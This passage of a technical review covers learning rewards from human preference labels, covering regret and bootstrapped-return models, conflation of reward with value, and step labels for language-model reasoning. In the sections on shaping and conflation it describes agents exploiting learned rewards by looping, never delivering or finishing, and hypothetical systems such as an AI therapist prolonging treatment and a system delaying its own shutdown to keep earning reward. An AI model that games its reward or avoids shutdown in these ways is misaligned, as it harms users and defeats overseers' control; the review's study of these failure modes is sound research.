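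Penalizing length restores some of the signal. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 for each further step, the two prefixes are equally long, and the optimal solver needs 12 more steps from P but only 7 from Q. The values become 0.76 and 0.86, and the probability of preferring Q rises to 0.62. But the penalty measures how much time a prefix wastes, so a serious misconception would still barely lower the score if the optimal solver could correct it in one line.

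The other option is to measure regret against a solver with realistic limits. Regret-based methods for language models use the behaviour policy as that solver. The result is no longer regret in the strict sense, because an advantage under an imperfect policy can be positive, as it was for Q. The score also depends on a particular model at a particular time, so a preference for P under one model can become a preference for Q under its successor.

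### The treasure grid, with numbers

In the example of P and Q, the annotators disagreed about how capable the solver was. People can also disagree about how the world works, and Marklund and Van Roy's treasure grid is about this kind of belief. They aim to recover what people want even when those people hold false beliefs.

Suppose the grid is seven cells wide, with the treasure in the rightmost column. The robot starts in the second column from the left. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the treasure gives 10, so a position $n$ steps from the treasure is worth $10 - n$. Path A goes one step left, to the edge, and path B goes two steps right.

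| Belief about the grid | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has walls | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| It wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

A person who believes the grid has walls thinks the left edge is six steps from the treasure, while a person who believes the grid wraps around thinks it is one step away. The reward terms are the same in both rows, so the two people disagree only about the value of the left edge. An algorithm that fits a reward function and a value function together can attribute this disagreement to the value function.

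The regret formula has no separate term for the annotator's beliefs about how the environment works. Suppose a grid has walls, but the annotator believes that it wraps around and therefore considers moving left the best move. An agent that has a correct model of the grid, and assumes that the annotator shares it, will infer that there is a large reward at the left edge, since that would make moving left optimal. The agent gets the annotator's goal wrong because it interprets the judgement using the grid's true layout instead of the layout the annotator had in mind.

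Marklund and Van Roy make the same point with chess. A person who only wants to win will often prefer sequences in which the opponent loses a queen. The reward function should reward only the win, and the value function should reflect the person's belief that capturing a queen makes a win more likely.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy turn this idea into a theorem about two sets of preferences, one over short segments, which people can compare, and one over complete futures, which nobody could watch but which an agent's behaviour will affect. They treat a future as a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over endless trajectories, and assume two axioms.

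The axiom of *reward representation* is that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total reward under some reward function. The total is computed with a discount factor approaching 1.

The axiom of *alignment* requires that the person always imagine segments continuing under the same policy and the same rules for the environment. Each segment then begins a lottery over possible futures, and the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer its lottery. Under the imagined rules, the share of time the robot spends in each state in the long run must also not depend on where it started.

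According to the theorem, if both axioms hold, some pair of functions $(r, V)$ reproduces all the person's choices between segments through the bootstrapped return. In any such pair, $r$ also captures the person's preferences between complete futures.

The proof of the first part takes every reward and subtracts the average reward per step in the imagined future. The leftover rewards then add up to a finite total for each end state, and that total serves as $V$. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which endless futures the person prefers.

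For the second part, Marklund and Van Roy compare segments that end in the same state, so $V$ cancels. Comparisons of single steps show which actions earn more reward. To measure how much more, they compare many repetitions of one action with a long random mixture of the best and worst actions. If the person switches preference when the mixture contains 70% of the best action, the repeated action's reward is 70% of the way from the worst action's reward to the best action's. This determines the reward function except for its unit and a constant added to every reward.

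Neither axiom requires the imagined policy or rules to be true. The person who believes the grid wraps around and the person who believes it has walls can both satisfy the axioms, and the theorem gives the same goal for both.

### What false beliefs can still spoil

The theorem's guarantee covers the reward function $r$ but not the value function $V$, which is as wrong as the annotator's beliefs. An agent that used the fitted $V$ to choose its moves would head for the left edge and hit the wall. The safe procedure is to discard $V$ after fitting and plan with $r$ and accurate knowledge of the environment.

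The person's beliefs also have to stay fixed. Someone who watches the robot walk through the left wall will probably change their mind about the grid during the session. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain and learn from what they see. Pooling labels causes a similar problem, because no single $V$ can describe a group in which some people expect the car to drive well and others expect it to crash. Fitting a separate $V$ for each person would help, but it would require many more labels.

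The theorem also assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return. If they judge by partial return, the method still works, because it can set $V$ to zero everywhere. If they judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, the method fails, and Marklund and Van Roy show that fitting partial return or regret also fails. The delivery subjects' judgements fell between regret and bootstrapped return, so the theorem may not apply exactly to real people. Marklund and Van Roy also suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would at least let the formula describe those judgements.

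Even the constant that the theorem leaves undetermined can matter in practice. It is harmless when a task never ends, because every trajectory then receives it equally often. But many tasks end, and programmers usually set all reward after the end to zero. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for ever.

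A more basic obstacle for written reasoning is that the proof relies on segments that end in the same state, and two different prefixes never do if the state is all the text so far. A value function that gives each prefix its own number could then explain every choice between prefixes, even with a reward of zero everywhere. The theorem rules this out only because it treats any list of states and actions as a trajectory, including lists that could never occur, and assumes that people can compare them.

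No annotator can compare impossible texts, so labels on prefixes alone can't separate goals from beliefs. An engineer would have to add something else, such as the assumption that reward arrives only with the final answer, or labels on finished solutions. The engineer can still fit reward and value together under such restrictions, but the result then depends heavily on them.

### When the agent is worse than the annotator thinks

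Dandekar and colleagues also consider false beliefs, but they ask what an annotator should believe about the agent for training to produce the best possible policy.

In their main example, a car can reach its destination by two routes. Path 1 runs straight along the edge of a cliff, and path 2 is longer but stays well away from it. Path 1 is better for a car that can repeat the route exactly and keep driving well afterwards. A car that learns the route imperfectly may go over the edge, on the part the annotator saw or later. An annotator who assumes perfect driving will recommend path 1 to a car that can't drive it safely.

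Dandekar and colleagues describe such judgements with a *belief-based* preference model. It is like regret, but replaces the optimal policy with $\pi_b$, the policy that the annotator expects the agent to have after training:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)$$

A smaller example shows why the agent's own future choices count as a risk. A safe action earns 0 points. A risky action leads to a state where the agent must choose again, and one choice earns 10 points while the other loses 10. An optimal agent should take the risky action and then collect the 10 points. An agent that chooses wrongly 60% of the time would lose 2 points on average after the risky action, so it should take the safe one. The agent makes both choices, but the annotator advises it on only the first.

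In this theory, an annotator's ideal belief is the one that leads them to give the labels that train the best policy. If the agent can learn any policy and people supply unlimited, error-free labels, the annotator should assume the agent is optimal. If the labels are few or contain errors, or the agent is limited, another belief may be better. Working out which one could require knowing how training will turn out, which annotators don't know.

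Dandekar and colleagues also calculate how much a mistaken belief can cost. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the annotator's estimate of one action's value and the ideal estimate. If $J$ is a policy's expected discounted return, $\pi_\delta$ is the policy trained on the annotator's labels, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy that any labels could have produced, then

$$J(\pi_\delta) \ge J(\pi^*) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

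The bound divides by $1-\gamma$ because an agent may keep returning to the state where the annotator was wrong. With an error of 0.2 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the loss is at most 2 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, it could reach 20. With no discounting, the usual choice for text, the bound is infinite.

The proof also makes strict assumptions: each segment contains a single step, the labels have no errors, and the trained policy is a lookup table that follows every label. It treats the action values of the ideal imagined policy as those of the trained policy, though these values can differ.

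When an annotator makes several mistakes, Dandekar and colleagues keep the same formula and use the largest $\delta$. Their bound seems too optimistic, because an annotator could underrate the best action and overrate a worse one in the same state, and the two errors would add up. Doubling the bound would allow for this. The formula is best taken as a reason to expect small errors to do limited harm in tasks where the future counts for less.

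### A simulated test of assuming the best

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with an agent that can't act perfectly, simulating both the agent and the labels. The agent moved on a 7-by-7 grid, losing 1 point for each move, gaining 200 for reaching the goal and losing 200 for entering either of two cliff cells. The start and the goal were in corners on the same side of the grid, with the cliffs between them, so the shortest safe route passed right beside the cliffs.

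The agent took random actions at a fixed noise rate between 0 and 0.5. A program labelled random trajectories with the belief-based formula, assuming a noise rate that could differ from the real one. A training algorithm then learned a policy directly from the labels. The table gives average returns, with the best result for each agent in bold.

| Noise the labels assumed | Agent noise 0 | Agent noise 0.1 | Agent noise 0.3 | Agent noise 0.5 |
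|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal agent) | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Labels that assumed an optimal agent worked best for agents with little or no noise, but labels that assumed the correct noise rate did better for the two noisier agents. Dandekar and colleagues explain that the labels that assumed optimality taught the noisy agents to walk beside the cliffs, where they often fell off.

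The support for matching beliefs to the agent is weaker than that summary suggests. At a noise rate of 0.1, labels based on the correct rate produced less than half the return of labels based on zero noise. At 0.3, the 95% confidence intervals of the best two results overlap slightly, so only the result at 0.5 clearly favours the correct rate over zero. The returns also don't fall steadily as the assumed rate moves away from the true one. For both noisier agents, assuming a little noise was worse than assuming none.

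The experiment shows that assuming an optimal agent can be a mistake, at least with this grid and training algorithm. It can't show how often that happens with human labels, or whether annotators could judge an agent's abilities well enough to do better.

Marklund and Van Roy can tolerate a false forecast because their agent recovers a goal and then makes its own plan, but Dandekar and colleagues can't because their agent treats each label as advice about what to do. A label comparing P and Q also acts as advice if training simply makes the model more likely to write the preferred prefix. A weak model's chance of success is 0.3 after P and 0.1 after Q, while a strong model's is 0.2 after P and 0.8 after Q. On those figures, an annotator should recommend Q if the trained model has more than a one in four chance of being the strong one.

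## What is learned when a forward-looking label is treated as reward

Most preference training fits the partial return, regardless of how people made their choices. If they chose based on what they expected to happen next, those expectations become part of the fitted reward function. This can be harmless, but in some cases the trained agent never finishes its task. Almost all the evidence comes from proofs, small worked examples and simulated labels.

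### When the misreading does no harm

Suppose an annotator chooses by bootstrapped return, and both segments start in the same state $s_0$. Subtracting $V(s_0)$ from both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the annotator's choices also fit the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T) - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

The right-hand side has one term per step, which is the form that the partial-return formula requires. An engineer who fits that formula can therefore match the annotator's choice probabilities exactly with

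$$\hat r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When transitions are deterministic, the state and action determine the next state, so even a reward function that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$ can take this form.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied rewards of this kind under the name *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains reward by moving to a state where $V$ is higher and loses the same amount by moving back. Over a complete task, the fitted rewards add up to the true return plus $V$ at the end minus $V$ at the start. If the annotator gives the end of the task a value of zero, every policy loses the same amount, $V(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the best.

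This works even if $V$ is badly wrong, as long as all the labels are based on the same $V$ and the policies eventually finish the task. An example is the treasure grid from the previous section, where each step subtracts 1 from the reward and the treasure adds 10. The grid has walls, but the annotator believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

| Move in the real grid | True reward | Fitted reward |
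|---|---|---|
| Left, from the second column to the edge | −1 | −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 |
| Left at the edge, into the wall | −1 | −1 + 9 − 9 = −1 |
| Right from the edge | −1 | −1 + 8 − 9 = −2 |
| Right from the second column | −1 | −1 + 7 − 8 = −2 |
| Right from the third column | −1 | −1 + 7 − 7 = −1 |
| Last three moves to the treasure | −1, −1, 9 | 0, 0, 0 |

From the second column, the false belief makes a step left look better than a step right. But a robot that plans to the end gets a total of −3 for going straight to the treasure and −5 for going by way of the edge. The true returns are 5 and 3, so the gap is 2 in both cases.

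The robot has to plan ahead. With discounting, a later loss of $V$ no longer fully cancels an earlier gain. If the discount factor were below about 0.73, the robot would go to the edge and walk into the wall forever. The discount factors that Christiano and colleagues used, 0.99 and 0.995, do not cause this behaviour in this grid.

### How the conditions fail

When two segments start in different states, subtracting each segment's starting value changes the comparison. If annotators compare single moves from anywhere on the map, they score a move as $r + V(s')$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to. The fitted reward is then also $r + V(s')$, which doesn't subtract the value of the state where the move began. The delivery van example shows how this affects the last few moves of a journey.

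| Move | True reward | Shaped reward, $r + V(s') - V(s)$ | Fitted reward, $r + V(s')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two cells away to one | −1 | 0 | 49 |
| From one cell away back to two | −1 | −2 | 48 |
| From one cell away to the destination | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Under the fitted reward, a van earns 48 or 49 for each move back and forth beside its destination but only a single reward of 50 for delivering, so the best policy never delivers. Marklund and colleagues recall a similar result from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent riding a bicycle for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

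The real delivery subjects gave the starting state about half the weight needed to prevent this. If people judged single moves with those weights, the van would still earn about 19 dollars for each move back and forth, compared with about 24 for delivering. So a partial correction may not be enough.

Comparing single moves from the same state doesn't fully solve the problem either, because adding the same number to every move out of a state leaves those comparisons unchanged. The labels therefore fit the harmless and harmful columns of the table equally well. Comparing longer segments can distinguish the two columns, because longer segments pass through different states.

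The same action can lead to different states by chance, but a reward function that depends only on the current state and action must assign the same reward whichever state follows. Marklund and Van Roy show how this can reverse the order of two actions. In their example, one action earns 0 and the other earns 0.5, and annotators value the states they lead to at either 1 or −1.

If the first action leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, the scores are 1 and −0.5, and 82% of choices favour the first action. If the outcomes are swapped, 92% favour the second. A reward function fitted to both kinds of pair ranks the first action higher whenever it leads to the good state in more than about 57% of the pairs. The reward function therefore depends on which pairs the researchers happened to show, even if the annotators' forecasts are accurate.

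Suppose an annotator thinks a van can drive on after hitting a sheep, and values its ending position at 45 dollars. The accident then costs 5 dollars in the fitted reward instead of 50.

An agent that never finishes can also keep the value of the state where it stops. Suppose finishing earns 10 and the annotator values the last state before the finish at 12. The fitted reward for the final step is then −2, so without a discount or a penalty for waiting, the agent does better to stop one step before the finish.

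When two segments have the same number of steps, a constant added to every reward cancels, so the labels can't determine it. The constant matters in tasks whose length can vary. Adding 2 to every fitted reward in the treasure grid leaves all such comparisons unchanged, but the robot then gets 1 point each time it walks into the wall, and it can do this for ever.

When annotators hold different beliefs, the pooled reward needn't equal the true reward plus the change in any annotator's forecast, or in the average forecast. In the treasure grid, an annotator who knows about the walls scores path B two points above path A, and one who believes in the wraparound scores it three points below. Averaging their scores would put B half a point behind. But training pools their choices, and they choose B 88% and 5% of the time, which averages to 46% and puts B only 0.14 points behind. The pooled result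 is close to the average of their scores when annotators disagree slightly, but not when they disagree widely.

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, adds that people may track things that the agent's state description omits. An annotator who remembers that a robot has already tried a door will value the same position differently on the second visit. If the agent's state leaves out that history, no fixed $V$ fits even one person's labels.

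### Reconciling this with the robustness table

Marklund and Van Roy examined what happens when people choose by one formula and engineers fit another. Their table shows whether unlimited labels would lead to a reward function that matches people's goals. The version below puts correct and false beliefs in separate rows and assumes that the agent knows how the environment works.

| People choose by | Engineers fit partial return | Engineers fit regret | Engineers fit bootstrapped return |
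|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The "No" for fitting partial return to bootstrapped choices is compatible with the shaping result, which covers the narrower case in which segments share a starting point and the reward function can depend on the next state. Marklund and Van Roy allow segments to start anywhere, and their reward functions depend only on the state and action. Their counterexample is the pair of actions whose order depends on the pairs shown.

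The two results also use different standards of success. In the rows for partial and bootstrapped return, Marklund and Van Roy require the fitted reward to rank all endless futures as the person would. Shaping can fail this standard because it subtracts different amounts from futures that start in different places. But an agent can't choose where it starts, so a reward function that ranks policies correctly in the agent's own environment is usually enough.

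They use this weaker standard in the rows for regret. They prove that replacing the reward with the advantage changes every policy's value from a given state by the same amount, provided that the environment follows the rules used to calculate the advantage. A "Yes" in these rows is therefore a weaker result than a "Yes" in the others.

False beliefs do more damage when people judge by regret than when they judge by bootstrapped return. In the treasure grid, an annotator who believes in the wraparound considers moving left at the edge optimal, with an advantage of 0, even when the clip shows the robot hitting the wall. If that advantage is used as reward, the robot can walk into the wall forever without penalty. An annotator who judges by bootstrapped return looks at where the robot ended up, so the robot loses 1 point for each failed attempt and does better by leaving.

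### What unlimited labels could reveal

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues ask how informative people's labels would be if people followed a given preference model exactly. They call the model *identifiable* if unlimited labels on all possible pairs of segments are always enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

The regret model is provably identifiable. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in every state. Any reward function that produces the same ranking must therefore have the same optimal actions. The proof covers both people who always choose the segment with less regret and people who sometimes make mistakes.

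The partial-return model can fail in three ways.

If people make no mistakes when labelling, their labels show which outcomes are better but not by how much, so we can't use them to decide whether to take the gamble from the previous section. Economists call this an *ordinal* utility function, and decisions under risk require a *cardinal* one.

The same thing can happen even when chance plays no part. Suppose an agent can leave a room at once for a penalty of 10, or take two steps with equal penalties. The two steps are better if the penalty for each is 4, but the immediate exit is better if it is 6. People who compare single moves by partial return prefer a step to the exit in both cases, so the better route can't be determined from their labels. Knox and colleagues show how to build an example like this for segments of any fixed length.

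The second failure is that the unknown constant can make an agent avoid its goal. This can happen even when people make mistakes. Regret doesn't have this problem, because a constant that changes the best behaviour also changes which segments have zero regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers often force every episode to last the same number of steps.

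Finally, if each segment contains a single action, its partial return is the same under every discount factor, so the labels can't show how much people care about the future. Most of the best-known work on language models uses single-action segments, with a complete reply as the action.

The proof for regret still depends on people recognising optimal decisions, even ones that turned out badly.

### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

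If people choose by regret and an engineer fits a partial-return model to their choices, the learned function estimates the optimal advantage, because regret is itself a sum over steps. This holds wherever the segments start. Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper examines how treating this function as a reward affects the trained policy.

If the advantage estimate is perfect, treating it as reward still leads to optimal behaviour. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others have less, so the most an agent can collect from any state is zero, which it gets by always acting optimally. The discount factor therefore no longer matters. In an appendix to the preprint, Knox and colleagues show that this is potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential, which Ng and colleagues had recommended because it makes a task so easy to learn.

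Real estimates contain errors, and the labels don't determine the constant. If the best action in some state has an estimated advantage of 0.1 instead of 0, and the agent can return to that state without losing what it gained, it can loop forever and keep collecting reward. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues say that the total reward of the best loop determines which of these happens, but they don't know how to predict its sign before training.

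Their remedy is to extend some segments past the end of the task, where nothing more happens and the reward is zero. Comparisons with these empty steps give the estimate a fixed reference point. In simulations on 30 randomly generated grid tasks, adding them brought the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way, and greatly improved the policies trained by treating the estimates as reward.

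An engineer who recognises the function as an advantage can skip reinforcement learning and act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest estimate in each state. Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change which action that is.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the same estimates in 1,080 runs, varying the task, number of labels, segment length and amount of noise. The resulting policies performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop predicted which policy would do better, and in the other two both policies were near-optimal. This suggests that the misreading often does no harm, but the grids had at most ten cells.

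A further test used 100 tasks on larger grids and 100,000 error-free labels for each estimate. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from the mistaken reward than from the true one, because the estimates gave it immediate feedback on each decision. Choosing the action with the highest estimate at each step did better still, with no further learning.

Knox and colleagues think this may explain why training on the partial return works so well even though the formula describes people's judgements poorly. A bias for or against ending the task often remained after the remedy, so they don't conclude that this training is safe. All the labels in these experiments came from a program that judged by regret, so the results don't show how often human labels would cause problems.

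Acting greedily also has risks. Marklund and Van Roy describe an agent in a good state, where staying gives a tiny negative reward. Leaving gives zero reward but takes the agent to a bad state, where every action gives a reward of -1. People who judge single moves by partial return will slightly prefer leaving, and an agent that treats their preference as an advantage will leave. Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only what happens in the clip would encourage these labels.

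Acting greedily also copies the annotator's mistakes. In the treasure grid, a greedy robot goes into the wall, while a robot that plans with the shaped reward can find the treasure. Acting greedily is better when people judge decisions and judge them well, but recovering a reward and planning with it is safer when their forecasts are unreliable.

### Treating means as ends

Using the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the best policy, but using the value function can produce the worst one. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example.

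The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward $M$ before returning to the ordinary state. People want the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move on.

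With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step, while one that stays on the stepping stone gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it is 5. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while moving on averages only about 1.03 because the agent has to wait so long for its next chance. Any learned reward above 0.99 at the stepping stone, about 1% of the reward for the goal, is enough to keep the agent there.

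Marklund and colleagues define *conflation* as a learned reward that mixes the true reward with the optimal value, which in this continuing task measures future reward relative to the long-run average:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

up to a change of scale and an added constant. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is greater than 0 and at most 1. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough to keep the agent on the stepping stone. Their first theorem generalises this: whatever the degree of conflation, the best policy for the learned reward is the worst for the true one if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

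They also show that ordinary preference training can produce complete conflation. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state by bootstrapped return, and the learned reward depends only on the state a move reaches. Two such moves differ only in the value of the states they reach, so the learned reward must equal that value plus a constant. In the example, if the ordinary state has a learned reward of 0, the stepping stone gets about 97 and the goal about 99, and the agent stays on the stepping stone.

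These comparisons share a starting state, so shaping would also fit them perfectly. A reward function that takes both the start and end states of each move as input could give staying on the stepping stone its true reward of −1, since staying doesn't improve the agent's prospects. The labels and the quality of fit are the same either way, so the trained agent's behaviour depends on which inputs the engineer gave the reward function. Even with both states as input, comparisons of single moves don't force the function to take the harmless form. Longer segments make the conflation less complete, but Marklund and colleagues still expect severe misalignment.

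They identify two features that make a task vulnerable. The agent can't revisit the rewarding state often, and it can stay in or keep returning to a state with poor rewards but excellent prospects.

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both, since the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key and completing the level ends the game. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The result fits the theory well, but one game can't show how common the problem is.

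Their more practical examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then for longer periods. If the learned reward counts each short success as good in itself, the system could earn more by repeating one-minute exercises than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming. In another example, people want a system to shut down. If it earns reward for each step towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking such steps.

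Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a provider would probably notice the therapist's behaviour and correct it, but the system might then settle on another intermediate goal. They also acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to match their formula for conflation exactly. The three-state example proves that a small error can be disastrous, but how often such errors occur in real training is unknown.

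### Whole chatbot replies

Most language-model training avoids these loops because it compares complete replies, treats each as a separate task and counts its score once. This effectively sets the discount factor between turns to zero.

Under the partial-return interpretation, a discount factor of zero is hard to justify because later turns of a conversation matter. But if annotators judge by regret, their judgements already reflect those later turns. The score then estimates the optimal advantage, and it is right to choose the reply with the highest score. Knox and colleagues point out that both interpretations lead to the same code and the same policy, so the misreading changes only how engineers explain what they are doing.

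The same holds if annotators judge by bootstrapped return. Two replies to the same prompt share a starting state, so subtracting that state's value doesn't change which reply is better. It also doesn't matter that models write one token at a time, since the score arrives only with the last token. Training still rewards the model for any mistakes annotators make about what will happen later, but it can't reward the model repeatedly for the same forecast.

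Treating a forward-looking label as reward can create a bad incentive when developers add up scores over several turns. Suppose a user wants help with a tax form, and the only true reward is 1 for solving the problem. Annotators expect a success rate of 0.8 if the assistant first asks a useful question and 0.6 if it answers immediately. An assistant that chooses the reply with the higher score asks the question. But if the reward model gives 0.8 to each useful question and training adds up the scores, two questions earn 1.6, which is more than the reward for solving the problem, so the assistant has an incentive to keep asking.

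Subtracting the value of the conversation before each reply would remove this incentive. But comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't reveal that value, because it is the same for both replies. A reward model can therefore rank replies correctly at every turn and still give misleading totals over a conversation. The same problem occurs within a single reply when annotators or programs score unfinished reasoning and training adds up the step scores.

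## Step labels in language-model reasoning

Developers who train language models to reason often score each step of a solution. A process reward model learns to predict these scores, and developers use it to choose between finished solutions, guide a search, or provide reward in training. Datasets define a "good" step differently, and the definition determines whether it makes sense to add up the scores. Most step labels come from programs and language models. The main exception is PRM800K, a large set of human labels from OpenAI.

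### Three meanings of a good step

Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It has written that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each make 101, and it would reach the right answer from here nine times in ten. The table shows four possible next steps, with invented success rates.

| Next step | Valid? | Chance of success afterwards | Change from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 50 such pairs." | Yes | 0.98 | +0.08 |
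| "We need the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100." | Yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Or add from the left: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10." | Yes | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| "There are 100 such pairs." | No | 0.40 | −0.50 |

The third step gets a different verdict in each column. It is valid, because every sum in it is correct. The solution can still succeed, and probably will. But the step makes success less likely, because it replaces a quick method with a long one that leaves many chances for error.

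The chance of success after a step is the value of the prefix that ends with that step, and the change in that chance is the step's advantage. Unlike the step's validity, both depend on which model or person continues the reasoning.

Even judging validity requires a convention for steps that follow correctly from an earlier wrong step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) judges each step given the steps before it, so such a step passes. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) instead looked for the first significant error, and every later step counted as incorrect. Their definition of an error, from a 2022 paper by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, also combines two of the meanings. A step is an error if its reasoning is incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right answer without revising it.

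A true statement without a proof is another borderline case. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates steps into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. At three successive points in training, the *LeanPRM* model flagged a step earlier than the benchmark's answer 158, 236 and 379 times. *LeanPRM* attributes most of the gap to the difference in convention, but didn't test this directly. Formal checking can also mislabel a mathematically sound step, as in one example where the translation named a library theorem in a form that the software didn't accept.

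### What OpenAI asked its labelers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A step counted as neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and as positive if it also progressed towards the solution. All other steps were negative.

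The detailed instructions define "progress" more loosely than a change in the chance of success, which is what the word suggests. In the second phase of the project, which produced about 95% of the labels, the top rating went to steps that a smart person might reasonably try, even if they led in the wrong direction, as long as this wasn't immediately obvious. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from attempts that don't work out. A labeler who followed these instructions could therefore give the top rating to a step that made success less likely.

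The instructions asked labelers for some foresight. Labelers were supposed to give the lowest rating to a step that led to an immediately obvious dead end, and to notice when a solution stalled. For example, listing the last digits of the first few powers of 2 helps to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$. Somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power, labelers were supposed to move from the top rating to the middle one, even though each line was as valid as the one before, because by then the solver should have spotted the pattern.

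Other rules had nothing to do with whether a step was likely to lead to a solution. If a labeler would need pencil and paper to check a step, the step got the lowest rating even if it was correct.

An annotated example that OpenAI published with the data shows how rough the distinction between neutral and positive could be. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step restates the aim, and the labeller rated it neutral because it makes no progress. The second step proposes factoring both numbers into primes, which the reference solution also does, but the labeller rated it neutral too. The third step factors 200,000 incorrectly. The labeller rated it negative, which ended the labelling of that solution.

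When Lightman and colleagues scored solutions, they counted neutral steps as positive, which removed most of what the labelers had recorded about progress. The PRM800K labels are therefore best read as judgements of whether a step was acceptable, which mostly means valid, easy to check and not obviously hopeless. They provide little evidence about how far people look ahead, because nobody measured or varied what the labelers expected to happen next. The labelers also knew the correct final answer, though they didn't see a worked solution.

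Similar criteria have since spread to synthetic data in other subjects. *VersaPRM* (2025) also counts a step in the wrong direction as good if it is a logical approach.

### Labels from sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with a program. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated it as follows:

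1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution that a model has written step by step.
2. Cut the solution off after the step to be labelled.
3. Have a language model, the "completer", write $N$ continuations from that point. Wang and colleagues used eight.
4. Compare each continuation's final answer with the known one.

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise. This method labelled every step in about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems, with no human annotation.

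The soft label measures how often the completer succeeds from a given point, so it is already an estimate of value under that solver. An arithmetic slip gets a good label if the completer corrects it, and a clever substitution gets a bad label if it is too hard for the completer to finish.

Wang and colleagues compared the completer's labels with human annotations of 160 steps. Labels from larger completers agreed better with the annotations. Agreement fell when they removed the problems from the completer's training data, so the labels depend on what the completer has already learned. The researchers concluded that a completer should learn the problems in advance.

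The hard label may look like a judgement about validity, but it is also a value. If one continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a positive hard label is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

This is the success rate of a solver that gets $N$ attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best one. A step with only a 10% chance of success per attempt gets a positive label 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% of the time with eight, and almost always with 64. The formula fits what Wang and colleagues observed. With four continuations from their largest completer, hard labels matched the human annotations 86% of the time. As they added continuations, hard labels matched less well, which they attributed to false positives, while soft labels moved closer to the annotations. They still trained on hard labels, because these fitted a standard training pipeline and the resulting models performed about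 as well as those trained on soft labels.

Some developers combine labels with different meanings. *OpenR* (2024) trained one process reward model on data from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, with each step labelled plus or minus. A plus in PRM800K means that a person found the step acceptable, while a plus in Math-Shepherd means that some continuation from the step reached the correct answer, so the model's score has no single interpretation.

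### Adding chances as if they were rewards

Kim and colleagues object that developers often treat rollout labels as local rewards, even though the labels depend on how the reasoning is expected to continue.

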